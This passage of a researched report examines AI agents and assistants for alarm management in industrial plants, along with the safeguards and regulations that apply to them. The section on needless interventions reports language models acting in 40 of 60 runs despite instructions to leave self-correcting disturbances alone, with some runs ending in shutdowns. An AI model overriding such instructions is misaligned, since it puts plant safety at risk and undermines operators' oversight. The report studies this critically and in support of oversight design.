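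Escalation appears only in a separate offline analysis. For each scenario, a program simulated the available actions one at a time and selected the safest. In the four scenarios where the condenser lost most of its cooling, no single action kept the plant within its limits, so the program selected escalation.

Adding a call to the operator as the last step would help only if the operator still had enough time to act. The simulation paused while the agents worked, but a real plant would keep moving towards a shutdown. The table shows the estimated minutes left before shutdown if an agent took the average time to make one decision and then called. These estimates assume that the monitor detects the fault after 1.5 minutes, as it did in a separate test on a condenser fault.

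| | Condenser loses cooling | Condenser loses cooling, then a pump fails and a drum leaks |
|---|---|---|
| From first fault to shutdown, with no agent | 13.2 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| Left when the monitor detects the fault | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| Left after GPT-5 nano's decision, with simulation | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| Left after Mistral's decision, with simulation | 5.0 | about 1 |

In the harder case, the slower agent would leave the operator about a minute to understand three faults and the agent's failed proposals. Faster computers would shorten the delay, but the operator would still receive the problem later than without the agent.

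Engineers can avoid much of this delay by running the offline analysis in advance. If no permitted action can fix a fault, the system should call the operator as soon as the monitor detects it, while the agent keeps working. The operator can do things the agent cannot, such as sending someone to restore the cooling water or beginning an orderly shutdown.

This depends on an accurate diagnosis. The fixed diagnosis program put a true fault first in only 14 of the 20 scenarios, but had one among its top three in all 20. It would be safer to call if any of the top three is on the list of faults the agent cannot fix, though that would also produce some calls about faults the agent could have handled alone.

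### Acting when the plant would recover by itself

An agent also has to avoid intervening when the plant doesn't need it. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested this on another simulated chemical plant. Four configurations of language models each supervised the plant in 39 runs of 48 hours. In 15 of the 39, the basic controllers could keep the plant within its limits without help.

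The models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, although they had instructions to leave self-correcting disturbances alone and an exact forecast of the next six hours without intervention. One of these interventions led to a shutdown. Two more shutdowns occurred in the other 96 runs, one after an early misdiagnosis and one after the model replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

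Every action the models took in those three runs had passed the safety checks, which included a six-hour simulation for most types of action. But the checks assessed each action separately, and the damage came from several acceptable actions in a row, which slowly drained or overfilled a vessel.

Needless interventions would probably be more common in a working plant, where most disturbances are minor. If one disturbance in ten needs action, and a model acts on that one and on two-thirds of the other nine, six of its seven interventions are needless. An operator would have to keep track of all seven, because each changes how the plant is running.

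Alhazmi also compared the models with simpler methods. A table of nine fixed rules avoided every shutdown and intervened needlessly in only four of 15 runs. A full set of conventional advanced controls avoided every shutdown with no needless interventions and produced more than any of the models.

The models were much better than the rules at diagnosis. The final diagnosis from the main model, Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort, was correct in 26 of 39 runs, compared with three for the rules. This suggests that such models may be more useful for explaining a fault to the operator than for acting on it. The model's first diagnosis was correct in only ten runs, perhaps partly because there was little evidence at that point, so an operator who received only that diagnosis would often be misled.

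Alhazmi proposes a gate that blocks the model from acting when the plant would stay within its limits anyway. In a small pilot with another model, the AI ran the plant without handing over to an operator 41% of the time with a cautious gate, down from 100%. An agent restrained this way may therefore need an operator available most of the time, which would remove much of the reason for using the agent.

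### Assistants that explain, rank or close alarms

The systems real plants have begun to use have less authority. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes one at two gas power plants. When an engineer or operator asks what could have caused an alarm or shutdown, the assistant traces back through the plant's control logic to find the signals that lead to it. It can read plant data but cannot send commands.

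Fixed software does the tracing, and a language model explains the result. In an earlier version, the model planned its own search. On 40 test questions, another language model scored the newer version's answers at 94% and the earlier version's at 85%. The slowest 5% of answers took at least 13 seconds with the newer version and at least 109 seconds with the earlier one, a delay that would matter during an upset.

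The assistant lists possible causes of an alarm, and a person or another program must check the plant's data to find the actual one. In a replay of an October 2025 shutdown, the trace led to a mismatch between a valve's commanded and measured positions. Stored data then showed that the command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the valve stayed near 97. Fu and Gabriel report no measurements of whether the assistant helps operators respond faster.

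At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, an AI system from Honeywell gives operators advice based on past alarms and the responses that worked. According to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), the system covers more than 300 alarm tags on a unit that breaks down heavy oil, and the refinery's experts approved its guidance. A process control engineer there said it was most valuable to newer operators. The refinery was still evaluating the system in June 2026.

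The same pilot predicts drops in steam pressure, which can shut down a compressor. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports that it predicted five drops an average of 12 minutes ahead, enough time to switch off less important equipment. This is a good example of an alert with a defined response. But both articles come from presentations at Honeywell's own events, and neither gives the number of false warnings operators received.

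*Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring* (2026) applies a similar read-only approach to power distribution. Operators can ask plain-language questions about data from a line with battery storage. The paper's tests used a simulation.

A simple rule can outperform a language model at ranking alarms. In *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) simulated alarm storms in telecommunication networks, where they knew the true cause of every alarm. Choosing the device that raised the earliest critical alarm found the cause 65% of the time. A language model found it 60% of the time, or 62.5% when it could also query a map of the network. The simple rule would have failed at Milford Haven, where the shut valve raised no alarm, but it is a useful baseline for any supplier's ranking tool.

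The closest work on AI that closes alarms without human review comes from computer security, where the first stage of review either closes an alert or escalates it to an analyst. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) argues that automated methods have not yet reliably kept both missed attacks and needless escalations low. Plants would likewise have to keep both missed faults and needless escalations low, but with rarer faults and less time to correct a mistake.

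### What the operator gains and loses

The time an AI saves by closing alarms depends on the shift. The Toledo console received 4.85 alarms an hour in January 2022, or 58 in a 12-hour shift. At 19 seconds per alarm, the figure from the simulator experiment with professional operators, an AI that closed 80% of them would have saved about 15 minutes a shift. It would save far more in a flood, but most shifts have none.

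However, the operator would know less about the plant on every shift. If a pump fails and the agent starts the standby within two minutes, the alarm clears and production continues, but the plant no longer has a spare pump. An operator who doesn't know this might approve maintenance that depends on the spare, or be surprised when the next failure has no easy remedy. After a successful recovery, the screen should therefore keep showing a note such as "no standby reflux pump", even if the alarm needs no attention.

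Operators also lose practice. If a console has 60 faults a year that need a response and five operators share the shifts, each handles about 12. If an AI handles 80% of the faults, each operator is left with two or three, mostly the ones it couldn't solve. Automation takes over the routine work through which people learn the process and leaves them the cases that require the most skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, and Alhazmi cites the same problem in chemical plants.

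Simulator training can replace some of this practice, but it takes operators away from the console. A plant could also let operators handle routine faults themselves on quiet shifts, with the AI monitoring and stepping in only if time is running out. Responses would sometimes be slower, but operators would get practice in time they would otherwise have spare. This would be a mistake for faults that leave only a few minutes to respond.

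### Safeguards and their costs

The most important safeguard is a set of safety alarms that go directly to the operator, whatever the AI does. They need their own sensors and their own connection to the operator's screen, since an AI that gets a false level reading will probably also misjudge any alarm based on that reading. The extra instruments cost money, and the broken backup alarm at Texas City showed that they need regular testing.

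These alarms also keep sounding during a flood, so a plant with an AI filter still needs alarm rationalization to choose them carefully. If 5% of the alarms in the 75 minutes before the Toledo fire had bypassed an AI filter, the operators would have received about five every ten minutes. If every high-priority alarm had bypassed it and the plant had set priorities as Milford Haven did, with 87% high, they would have received 89 every ten minutes.

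A visible log of closed and withheld alarms lets the operator check what the AI has done. Each entry should show the equipment, the time, the reason and whether the reading is still getting worse. If the reading worsens by a set amount, the alarm should return to the alarm list. This rule could have brought back the high-level alarms that an operator shelved at Toledo.

Reading the log takes time too. An operator who spends one minute on it every half hour uses 24 minutes of a 12-hour shift, more than the 15 minutes the AI saves on a quiet shift. It may be better to show all alarms on quiet shifts and turn on the filter only when the alarm rate climbs. But the display would then change just as an upset begins, so operators would need to practise the change.

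Sampled review can show how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it closes 500 alarms a week, five of them wrongly, and an engineer examines a random 50. The chance of finding at least one mistake is about

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

At five minutes each, this takes about four hours a week. After six weeks, the chance of having found at least one mistake rises to 96%, but by then the AI has wrongly closed about 30 alarms and the engineer has probably found three. Random review gives a good estimate of the error rate, but it misses most individual errors and usually comes too late to prevent harm. The engineer should therefore review every closed alarm whose consequences could be severe, preferably on the same shift, and sample only the rest.

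Reviewers should look at the readings before they see the AI's explanation, just as a new shift at Marshall would have done better to start from the pressure records. Engineers can also add a few test cases in which the AI closed an alarm it should clearly have escalated. If reviewers approve those closures, the review is not working.

### What three sets of rules require

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* warns that alarm errors from AI can distract operators and cause further mistakes, and that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. It recommends comparing false positives with the base rate of true positives.

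The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Using OperAItor's agents in a real plant would be hard to reconcile with this, even with independent interlocks, because a bad command can bring a shutdown closer. The guidance also recommends logging AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. This is useful for alarms because an alarm acknowledged by an agent would otherwise look as if the operator had seen it.

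The guidance doesn't limit how much work an AI may create for operators. Its fictional example of a generator monitor caps network bandwidth use at 80% and targets 25% less downtime, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". A plant could just as easily set a numeric limit on the operator's time.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duty of human oversight does not yet apply to critical infrastructure. The duty was originally set to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. The law firm Cooley identifies that law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. A table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists critical infrastructure in this group. Some other parts of the Act apply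 later, and according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

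The Act only partly covers the plants considered here. Its 2024 text lists AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but not in oil refining, although AI built into some regulated equipment can qualify by another route. It also exempts listed systems that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk. A supplier might argue that a program that summarises alarms fits this exemption, but the argument would be weak if the program decides which alarms the operator sees.

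The US pipeline control-room rule (49 CFR 195.446 for hazardous liquids and 192.631 for gas) deals most directly with alarms, though it has no provisions specific to AI. Pipeline companies whose controllers use a computerised control system must have a written alarm management plan. At least once each calendar month, they must identify safety-related points that have produced false alarms, had their alarms inhibited, or carried forced or manual values for longer than the work required. They must also check alarm settings and descriptions every year.

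An alarm that an AI withholds is in practice an inhibited alarm, so it would make sense to include it in the monthly review. Whether the rule already requires this probably depends on how the AI connects to the control system. A monthly review would reveal a pattern of alarms the AI wrongly closed, but it would be far too slow to catch a single one in time.

The same rule comes closest to limiting an operator's workload. A company must measure the content and volume of the activity directed at each controller once each calendar year, at most 15 months apart, to make sure controllers have enough time to analyse and react to alarms. The measurement covers general activity as well as alarms, so it should include the time spent checking AI flags, reading a log of withheld alarms and correcting an agent's actions.

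| | CISA guidance | EU AI Act | US pipeline rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Oversight duty binding from 2 December 2027 | Binding now |
| False alarms | Compare them with the base rate | No specific review | Review each month |
| Withheld or inhibited alarms | Log the AI's inputs and outputs | Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Review inhibited safety-related alarms each month |
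| Operator skill | Maintain the ability to work without AI | Competence, training and authority to oversee the system | Training on abnormal conditions, using a simulator or tabletop exercise |
| Limit on operator workload | None | None stated | Yearly check for sufficient time, but no number |

None of the three sets a maximum number of AI flags or minutes of checking per shift. The EU's requirement for effective oversight might rule out an extreme load, such as 900 flags a shift, but a plant and a regulator could disagree about almost any lower number. The US rule's yearly check is more concrete, but a company that installs an AI just after one check could wait up to 15 months for the next. It would be better for the company to measure the controllers' workload before the installation and again within the first few weeks, including at least one shift with an upset.
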